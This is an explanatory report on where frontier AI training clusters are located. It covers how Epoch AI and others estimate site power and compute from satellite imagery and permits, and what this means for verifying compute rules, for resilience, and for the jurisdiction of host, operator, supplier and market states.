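# Where Frontier AI Training Clusters Are Built, and What That Means for Verification and Resilience

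## What a frontier training cluster is and why its location matters

A frontier training cluster is a very large group of specialized computer chips, joined by a fast network, on which a company trains one of the most capable AI models of its day. The biggest clusters fill whole data center campuses and draw as much electricity as a city. Few exist, and most are in the United States. The host government can inspect or close a campus far more directly than any foreign government can. A company that loses a campus to an attack, a long blackout or an order from the host government loses much of its computing capacity at once and may need years to rebuild it.

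### What a cluster consists of

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. ("Compute" means the processing capacity of AI chips, and also the amount of calculation they perform.) In practice the parts are usually close together, because chips that train a model jointly have to exchange results constantly, and distance slows each exchange.

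The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from a research group that tracks AI hardware. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release it. This outdoor equipment is bulky, which is why so many sites can be identified in satellite images. Supplying the electricity is also difficult because the load of AI servers can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. *The AI and energy nexus continues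 to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 summary from the International Energy Agency, gives this problem as a reason for installing batteries.

In its database, Epoch AI defines a site as one or more buildings that are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than about 10 km apart) and share an operator or hardware owner. The buildings need not share a network, so one site can hold several clusters.

This report uses two measures of size. IT power is the electricity a site's computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead, which add 20 to 50%. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit of computing performance equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compares the power draw of a one-gigawatt site to that of around a million American homes.

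Sites rank differently by power than by compute. In November 2026, the largest known site by IT power was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It had 1,037 megawatts but ranked third by compute, with 818,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 1.1 million H100e with only 946 megawatts. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for compute every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If both trends hold, the compute that a record site gets from each watt will double roughly every two years, and a rule that capped sites in megawatts would loosen at the same pace.

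### Training and inference

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which determine its output for any input. A training run is the continuous computation that adjusts these weights over and over until the model performs well. During a run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state that they can resume from if something breaks. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference.

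The standard unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 FLOP and a chatbot's reply at around 10^14, so one run takes as much calculation as a trillion replies. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. Epoch AI puts the planned OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the full campus could in theory repeat that run in about three days. In practice it would take longer, because chips never sustain their peak rate for a whole run.

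Developers build clusters this large partly because the compute that goes into frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. They also need compute for much more than the final training run. Ostrovsky cites estimates for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in which final runs account for less than a quarter of research and development compute. The rest goes to experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models. The same chips can also serve users. "Training cluster" therefore describes what a group of chips can do, and an outsider who has found the building still does not know how the chips are being used.

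Training doesn't need to be near users because nobody is waiting for a response. Whether inference does is more disputed. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats inference as sensitive to transmission delay and says it benefits from being close to users. Calculations in Epoch AI's explainer suggest that this benefit is small for text. A signal travels about 200,000 km per second, so it takes 12.5 milliseconds to cover the 2,500 km from Texas to New York and 50 to cover the 10,000 km to Tokyo. A model that writes 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so either delay adds little to the wait. Proximity still matters for self-driving cars and some games, and it can save bandwidth, but a company could answer most chatbot questions from another continent.

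Developers can build training clusters far from people, but few have done so, at least in the United States. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction there lie within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. This is probably more because workers, substations and gas lines are easier to find near towns than because the data centers need to be close to chatbot users.

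### What decides where companies build

Power is the first constraint on where clusters can be built. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 2.5% of China's power generation, 5% of America's, a quarter of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Power therefore limits which countries can host a whole industry much more than which can host a single site. The largest campus then in planning, at 3.3 gigawatts, would take about 5% of French generation, which would be difficult but possible to deliver to one place.

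A country with enough electricity may still be slow to connect a customer. Developers call the wait between requesting a grid connection and receiving the contracted megawatts "time to power". *As Data Centers Grow, So Do Energy and Economic Concerns* (Lovely, 2026) cites an American average of four years, compared with 18 to 24 months to put up the building. Waiting is expensive because of the computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for that hardware. The electricity bill is modest by comparison, as Ostrovsky points out, so a company will pay well over the usual price to get power sooner.

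Many developers therefore plan to build their own gas plants. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days this way. But IEA analysts calculate that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand. Gas turbines are also scarce, so it is unclear whether on-site plants are the faster route for the industry as a whole.

Permits and public opinion also affect where data centers are built. Texas attracts projects with plentiful gas and light regulation. Elsewhere, residents object to the water use, the effect on power prices and the small number of jobs. Brookings notes that some American counties have moratoriums on new data centers and that some state legislatures are considering them. Governments abroad compete for the same projects with cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies. Some also provide capital, which companies need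 because data center investment has outgrown what they can fund from their own balance sheets. Sovereign wealth funds in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have bought into AI infrastructure, which has helped draw sites to the Gulf.

Analysts disagree about how much these obstacles slow construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that as many as half of the world's projects due in 2026 could slip, with up to 11 gigawatts announced but showing no sign of construction. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, reject the "half delayed" story. They accept that delays and cancellations happen but object to reports that treat unfounded gigawatt announcements as fact. Both positions imply that an announcement is poor evidence that a site will be built.

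None of these commercial motives concerns whether an inspector could check the site or how a developer would carry on without it. Brookings complains more broadly that ordinary siting decisions do not account for national security risks.

### Verification

Governments that want to regulate advanced AI have reason to base their rules on compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes it possible to detect, measure and withhold large-scale computing. A rule might cap the amount of computation in any one training run, or require developers to test a new model for its usefulness to weapon makers before releasing it widely.

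Verification means checking that others keep such rules, with evidence that a distrustful party could accept. It is a matter of degree. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe its tools as ways to give one party greater confidence in another's compliance, usually by detecting violations. Two separate questions need answers:

- Are the declared sites, meaning those reported to the authority that checks compliance, keeping the rules?
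- Are there undeclared sites?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a slightly different distinction, between declared and undeclared *uses* of compute. A company could report a data center honestly and still run a forbidden job on some of its chips. In a classification by site, that violation falls under declared sites, where inspectors have to account for everything the known chips did, including whatever the operator left out of its reports.

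Nuclear inspectors learned the difference between the two questions in Iraq. In 1991 they discovered a secret weapons effort there, partly hidden inside the country's declared nuclear program, even though Iraq was already under international safeguards. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), its system had worked well for declared material but was poorly equipped to find undeclared material. The agency's board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. If inspectors find nothing wrong in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol, the agency's annual conclusion can be that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, while without the protocol it can cover only *declared* material.

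Location affects checking a declared cluster and finding an undeclared one differently. Checking a declared site requires access, which depends on the host state, the country where the site stands. Undeclared sites have to be found through what outsiders can see or through records of where the chips went. Scher and Thiergart expect chip records to be more reliable than a search for hidden buildings.

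### Resilience

Resilience is the ability to keep a function, or regain it quickly, after losing a site. Calling a placement resilient makes little sense without naming the function. For example, a fire at a campus might stop a training run for a year and interrupt service to users for an hour, but leave the model's weights safe.

Weights are the easiest of these to preserve, because a copy in another building survives the fire. But every additional copy gives a thief another place to try, and Brookings lists the theft of model weights among the main threats to overseas sites. How many copies a developer wants will therefore depend on whether it worries more about destruction or espionage.

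To resume a training run after a fire destroys the cluster, a developer needs a checkpoint and another cluster to run it on. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour and stores it off site, the fire destroys at most an hour of computation, which is trivial. The chips are harder to replace. Among the large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Unless the developer already controls a second cluster of similar size, or can rent one, training can't resume until a replacement is ready.

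An outage affects service to users first, and people notice within seconds. Service is also the easiest function to spread across sites, because each answer needs only a small part of a cluster and, for text, a distant site works nearly as well as a close one. Other sites need copies of the weights and spare chips to run them. If a company's other sites are already full, they provide no backup, no matter how many it owns.

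### The placement decision

Choosing or judging a training cluster's location involves four questions: which country, how many sites, how far apart, and how well protected. The country determines whose laws apply and which conflicts might reach the site. The number of sites affects how much is lost if one fails and how many places inspectors must visit. Distance between sites keeps one storm or grid failure from stopping them all, but makes it harder for their chips to work together. Protection includes guards, air defense, and security for the model weights, and it can make up for some, but not all, of a location's weaknesses.

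Brookings asks which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. This is more useful than asking whether frontier AI belongs abroad at all, because the answer can differ by function. A developer could train at home, keep a guarded copy of the weights in an allied country and serve users from a dozen others.

Some location choices help either verification or resilience but hurt the other. A second campus abroad may save a training run if the first campus fails, but it also gives inspectors another site to check and another government to ask for access. A single score for a location would hide this tradeoff, so verification and resilience need to be judged separately before they are weighed against each other.

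## Finding where the clusters are

No public database lists all of the world's AI data centers. Companies announce some sites and say little about others, and commercial directories vary in accuracy. Epoch AI maintains the best-documented open inventory, which covered 99 sites by early December 2026 and estimated the power and compute of each. Its researchers have no right to enter the sites and work from satellite images, permits, company statements and news reports, so their results are a fair guide to what a determined outsider can learn. Governments should be able to learn more because they have their own satellites and informants.

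### From a news report to a building

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers usually first hear of a site through an announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database, and then look for the building in images. They learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Knowing that some were in Madison County, they searched overhead images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it and recognized the design from an Amazon campus in Indiana. They also find sites by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park, they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site nearby.

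From above, a data center can look like a warehouse. Epoch AI relies on three features that warehouses and factories rarely have together:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row along the side of the building and sometimes have visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which in the United States looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables. In China a substation often sits inside a building of its own, and only the cables coming out of it give it away.

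Once the researchers have an address, they can use permits to find much of what the images don't show. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and the capacity of each. It may also contain blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. Developers have often sized their generators to carry a site's full load, so generator capacity is a rough guide to peak power. The largest AI sites increasingly install less backup, so the estimate needs to be checked against a second source.

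Analysts can also use satellite images to date construction. Pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free and frequent, and though coarse, they show land clearing and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the equipment that removes the heat is a clue to the power inside. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain explains that the team wants to know power first, because it can then estimate compute and cost, and that it often has little other information about power. The central formula is short:

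IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Researchers count the cooling units in the image. They estimate each unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Some of this capacity is overhead, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

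Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a check on the first part of the formula. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from this the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A site permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions, which matches the prediction almost exactly. But cooling capacity is only an upper limit on a building's heat load, and the actual load may be much lower. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the site's three buildings at 79 megawatts of IT power, well under half of the seven towers' cooling capacity.

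The whole chain from building to compute is easier to follow at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which has eight similar buildings. Epoch AI found six separate estimates of one building's total power capacity, some reported directly and others derived from the cooling model and from chip numbers. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI judged 147 the most trustworthy. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the corresponding IT power as 103 megawatts per building. The ratio between the two figures is about 1.4, which is also Epoch AI's default assumption for operators other than the giant cloud companies.

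The next step turns power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover everything that supports the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. For the Nvidia servers in the first Abilene buildings, their product is about 1.74. Each AI chip in those servers is rated at roughly 1,200 watts, so it needs about 2,100 watts of IT power, and 103 megawatts can support about 50,000 chips.

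The last step converts chips to H100e. Epoch AI takes each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the format it believes most frontier training runs use, and divides it by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Each chip in Abilene equals about 2.5 H100e. One building therefore holds about 127,000 H100e, and all eight hold 1,019,000 H100e with 824 megawatts of IT power.

Oracle, which owns the chips, later gave investors a consistent figure. On September 10, 2026, it said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 each. It gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI counts them as operational from November 1 because Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and Building 3 was ready about seven months later. A quarter of the campus's million H100e therefore depends on the assumption that the last two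 buildings will be finished at about the same pace as Building 3.

### How far off the estimates can be

Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. Errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, such as a known number of chips, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. That range probably understates the model's error, since the researchers tuned the model on the same reference data. They more cautiously estimate that 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a building estimated at 103 megawatts, this means a range of about 74 to 144 megawatts, with a one in five chance that the true value is outside it.

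Some errors come from misidentifying equipment. When the researchers applied their cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The fans were part of air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size than cooling towers do.

Guessing the wrong chip type can distort a compute estimate more than miscounting fans. Researchers seldom know which chips a building contains, so they usually infer the type from who owns the building, when it opened and what the owner was buying about three months earlier. The three Omaha buildings have the same estimated IT power, but Epoch AI credits the first, which opened in 2024, with 40,000 H100e and the third, from 2026, with about 111,000. An observer who got the power exactly right but the chip generation wrong could be off by a factor of almost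 three. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the type of chips, their number or their power use. Epoch AI's results are evidence against this for power, but its chip estimates still depend mostly on sales records.

Company disclosures sometimes allow a better test. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses a SpaceX investor filing on the Colossus 2 campus in Memphis to derive 946 megawatts of IT power for the summer of 2026. The cooling equipment in the images suggested about 850 megawatts, and the power supply about 900. Because the three estimates agree to within about 10%, a serious mistake is unlikely, at least at a site as conspicuous as this one.

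### Checking announcements against images

Analysts can also use images to test what companies claim. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by an imagery analyst who had contributed to Epoch AI's project, does this for two sites.

The first is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before supports this, showing disturbed soil inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". The timetable also slipped. Khazna first promised operation by the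 third quarter of 2025, and later said the initial phase would end in December 2026.

The second site is xAI's original Colossus in Memphis, where the company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs taken from an airplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35, and the study argues that satellite images would also have been good enough to expose the violation. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, local authorities approved 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. This is the closest thing so far to a verification exercise at an AI site. Outsiders compared the number of turbines with the permitted limit, found a breach and watched the operator correct it. They could do this because turbines stand outdoors, but a limit on training would apply to something inside the building.

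The same study shows how imprecise power estimates can be when they rely on images alone. Epoch AI's cooling calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The substations were more informative. The local utility had given the capacity of one as 150 megawatts, and the analyst inferred that a second of similar size, then under construction, would also supply about 150. The utility's later announcements confirmed this.

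### How much of the world the inventory covers

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its inventory covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It based the world total on its records of chip sales.

Much of the other 54% could probably be found by the same methods. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, prioritizes large sites, and has only recently begun to look hard outside the United States. Its coverage was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and rose to 44% by September 2026, largely because the researchers looked in more places.

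The figure also puts no upper bound on what someone could hide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global AI compute at 17.1 million H100e. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100e would be about 0.6% of that, while the confidence interval is 49 percentage points wide, so nobody could discover the cluster by adding up the known sites and looking for a shortfall. Better chip records would help, but existing records also have large gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, a range wider than the Abilene campus's total compute.

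An outside inventory is most useful for catching a government that leaves a gigawatt campus off its declaration to an inspectorate. Analysts would very likely notice the omission, because such a campus takes a year or more to build and its cooling equipment covers a large area. Coverage of 46% gives little reassurance about clusters designed to be inconspicuous, and 90% would not give much more.

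### Where the known sites are

The 99 sites in the inventory have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest, all in the United States, account for 28% of it. The table lists these five, the largest Malaysian site, and a Chinese site that runs on Chinese chips.

| Site | Chip owner | Known users | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
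| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown | 473 | 584,000 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | Unknown | 170 | 81,000 |

The ranking changes often. New Carlisle led by IT power in November, until Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by 300 megawatts. Texas has the most sites in the inventory, with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each and Nebraska and Iowa with four each.

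The largest site will probably be in the United States for a while. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that sites in Texas, Iowa and Louisiana would each be the largest in turn through the start of 2028, ending with Meta's Hyperion campus at about 3.7 million H100e. The largest foreign site in that projection, OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, would have about 2 million by then.

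Malaysia's position is newer and less certain. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that a campus in Johor grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026. More than half of the October figure comes from four buildings that still had construction around their edges in April. Epoch AI assumed it would take three months to finish them and three more to fill them with working servers. If the owner has had trouble getting chips, the real number could be much lower.

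The Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, has attracted attention as a measure of how far Huawei's chips lag behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its compute at 81,000 H100e. In early November, Epoch AI put this at 7% of Colossus 2's compute, but the share is about 5.5% after the upward revision of the Colossus 2 estimate. Horinger has nearly 14% of Colossus 2's IT power, so it gets less than half as much compute from each megawatt. Horinger does not represent all Chinese sites, since Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026.

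The researchers had no American-style permits to consult, so they judged from small signs whether Horinger's buildings were running. They looked for colored smears over the cooling tower fans, which appear when the fans are spinning because a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments. They also noted parked cars, water vapor above some towers, and a crane that suggested one building was unfinished. A local government notice helped date another building. For a future building, they multiplied the reported capacity by 76%, the occupancy rate for server racks in the surrounding district.

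Much larger Chinese sites may follow. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw around a gigawatt. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

### Why different counts give different maps

Several organizations have counted AI infrastructure by country, and their results look contradictory until one checks what each of them counted.

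Stanford HAI's figure covers all kinds of data centers, including the thousands that host websites and company records, so it is almost no help in finding where anyone could train a frontier model.

Researchers at the University of Oxford count cloud regions, which are groups of large, interconnected data centers where customers can rent computing. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that their most recent census covered nine American, Chinese and European cloud providers and found AI chips in 33 countries. Twenty-four of these countries had hardware suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only country in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

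This method counts a region with a few old chips the same as one with a hundred thousand new ones. In the first census, from October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found 27 regions with GPUs in China and only 22 in the United States (*Compute North vs. Compute South*). But eight of the American regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, and none of the Chinese regions did. None of the ten experts they interviewed, including three from large cloud companies, was willing or able to say how many GPUs any region had. A census of public clouds also leaves out private clusters, so a campus like Colossus 2 would not count toward the American total.

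Region counts can also fail to show how fast a country is changing. In the 2023 census, Malaysia had only one region with GPUs, and the best GPU available there dated from 2017. Three years later, the country has one of the largest AI sites in the world.

Counting chips, or the compute they provide, comes closer to what matters for training. Epoch AI first added up the performance of the GPU clusters it knew of in May 2025, and later used customs and production records to work out where chips have ended up since 2022. The second method should depend less on which sites are visible, which matters most for China. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the inventory were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Customs records also have weaknesses. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia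 in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

| Unit of the count | Source | United States | China |
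|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers of all kinds | Stanford HAI | 5,427 | Less than a tenth as many |
| Cloud regions with AI chips | Oxford census, via ITPro | 26 | 22 |
| Performance of known GPU clusters, May 2025 | Epoch AI | About 75% | 15% |
| AI compute by final location, since 2022 | Epoch AI | 72% | About 10% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | Epoch AI and Epoch AI | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |

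China has nearly as many cloud regions as the United States but about a seventh as much compute. The gap between the 10% of compute located in China and the 5% that Chinese companies own is harder to explain, because the two estimates use different data. Smuggled chips may account for part of the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is nearly 4% of the world total, and official sales records would tend to omit these chips.

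A map of users would look different again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. At Abilene, OpenAI uses Oracle's chips on a campus that Crusoe developed. Location matters most for an inspector's access, while ownership and use determine which companies have the records an inspector would want to see.

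### Where outside observation weakens

The methods above work best for large, recent American campuses. Data centers under 100 megawatts attract less news, and Epoch AI warns that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Some occupy existing commercial buildings and lack the features that analysts look for. Newer chips also let small sites hold more compute. With the chips now in Abilene, a 90-megawatt site could hold about 110,000 H100e, more than the largest AI data center had in September 2024.

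Even a large site is hard to find without a lead. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst doubts that anyone could identify big data centers from images alone, since the buildings may be too generic. Epoch AI's researchers succeeded in Mississippi, but they already knew the county and the company. In a country where the press is less free and permits are not public, investigators may never get a lead. Automated searches of whole countries might one day make one unnecessary, but the study describes them as still largely conceptual.

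Some data centers are harder to assess from the outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not work on it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space, but a builder who wanted to avoid attention could still choose it and accept a less efficient cluster. Building underground would hide the structure, but the site would still need to bring in electricity and release heat.

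Thermal infrared images may be the next way to find clusters. The Federation of American Scientists study proposes using them because they could show warm roofs, waste heat from chillers and active substations. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 meters across in thermal images. Ordinary satellite images are much better at tracking construction than at showing whether a finished site is in use, and thermal images could help with that too. Moving fans and water vapor, which Epoch AI used as evidence at Horinger, show that a building is giving off heat, but finding out how many of its chips are in use, and for what, requires access to the site or its records.

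The tenant can be the hardest thing to identify. Cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret, and one building may serve several customers. For DayOne Nusajaya, Epoch AI had satellite images, drone footage and the developer's own statements. It could estimate the site's power and name the likely chips, but not identify who owned them.

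## Working out which governments can regulate or inspect a site

Several governments usually have some authority over a large data center, and the kind of power each one has depends on its connection to the site. DayOne, a Singaporean company, runs a campus in Johor, Malaysia, that probably uses chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. If someone trained a model there and sold it in Europe, European regulators would have a claim to authority too.

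| Basis of authority | Who holds it | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Host state | Entering the site, granting or refusing permits, cutting power, seizing equipment | Officials can find the chips without learning what they compute |
| Nationality | Operator's home state | Ordering the company to hand over records or stop a service | The company may lack the records, or host law may forbid it to comply |
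| Chip exports | Supplier state | Attaching conditions to a license, refusing further chips | Much of the leverage goes once the chips arrive |
| Market | State where the developer sells the model | Demanding documents and tests, fining the developer, barring the model | A developer can keep a model off that market |

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) stress in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a legal claim becomes control only through enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states involved. For example, an American court can order an American company to produce any records it holds in Frankfurt. The order achieves little if the company kept none, and it starts a legal dispute if European law forbids the transfer.

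### Territory

Only the host state can lawfully send officials into a data center without another government's consent. It also decides whether a campus gets a building permit and a grid connection, and in an extreme case it can cut the power or seize the chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states with compute on their own soil are therefore better placed to impose rules on it. A state can write laws that cover computers abroad, but it will have trouble enforcing them, and other states may object. Territory could matter most to governments with no other leverage over AI developers. The United States has jurisdiction over many developers, and the European Union has a market they want to sell in, but a smaller country may have neither.

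These powers are blunt, since cutting the electricity stops everything on the campus, not only a forbidden training run. Seizure gives the host valuable hardware, but the host would still need staff, spare parts and software support to run it, and could not use the model weights if the developer had encrypted them well. Threatening to close a site is therefore a more credible way to get an operator to cooperate than to take over its work.

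Much of the host country's power belongs to local officials. In the United States, states and counties decide on zoning, air permits and often water. Some counties have imposed moratoriums, and Brookings reports that some governors are turning to new taxes on data centers' energy use. Local authorities have the most influence before construction. A county board can refuse a campus, but closing a running one would usually require a permit violation or a new law. Local officials also have little reason to ask about AI training, because no county permit covers the number of operations in a training run. By contrast, officials in Memphis could act on the number of gas turbines because the turbines needed permits.

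A moratorium on new data centers can also move compute out of a government's territory. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with a small pilot program. During the pause, developers turned to nearby Johor, Malaysia, where land and power were easier to get. Singapore saved electricity, but much of the region's new computing capacity is now in places that Singaporean inspectors have no right to enter.

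Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, for 12% of 775 data center projects outside the United States. The two most common causes were politics or regulation in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. The rate was 36% in Russia, 30% in Malaysia and 25% in the Netherlands, where environmental rules were a recurring problem. These figures depend on what the press reported, so a country with a freer press may look worse than it is.

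### The operator's nationality

A state may also regulate its own companies when they act abroad. For data centers, the best-known example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. It grew out of a dispute that began in 2013, when Microsoft refused to hand over emails it stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant did not reach Ireland. An appeals court agreed in 2016. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its possession, custody or control wherever the data are stored. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a customer who picks an American company's Frankfurt region is therefore choosing where to store its data, but is not putting the data beyond the reach of US law.

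The CLOUD Act helps investigators obtain stored data under a warrant or similar order, which is much narrower than a right of inspection. It does not authorize anyone to enter a foreign building, require the operator to log what its chips compute, or switch the chips off. It can also conflict with EU law. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company with staff and assets in both the US and the EU may therefore have to break one side's law to comply with the other's.

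Richardson and colleagues note that China has also passed laws that compel its companies to give the government data regardless of where they store it. They take up an earlier proposal to go further and have data center operators keep records of large computing jobs, check developers' statements about them and enforce limits. New legislation could require this of American operators abroad. The host state would probably want a say, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the US government would have to negotiate such claims through diplomacy.

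How useful an order to a site's operator would be depends on what the operator can see. A cloud company that owns the servers knows who rents them, for how long and how many at a time. A landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling knows the terms of the lease and how much electricity the tenant uses. People call both "operators", but a government will learn much less from an order to the landlord.

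### How much foreign compute the operators bring within reach

The Oxford census that found AI chips in the public clouds of 33 countries is the work of Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*. Their framework divides "compute sovereignty" into three levels:

1. How much AI compute stands on a country's territory.
2. The nationality of the companies that own the data centers.
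3. The nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

These levels correspond to the first three bases of authority in the table above. Market access has no corresponding level because the framework is about control of infrastructure, and a market regulator doesn't need to control infrastructure.

A country's rank can change greatly from one level to the next. ITPro reports that the European Union has 27 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, and the United States has 26. But European companies run only six regions worldwide, compared with 39 for Chinese companies and 87 for American ones, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least 61 of the American-run regions must therefore be outside the United States. At the chip level, dependence on Nvidia is widespread, although American and Chinese cloud companies are investing in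 their own chips.

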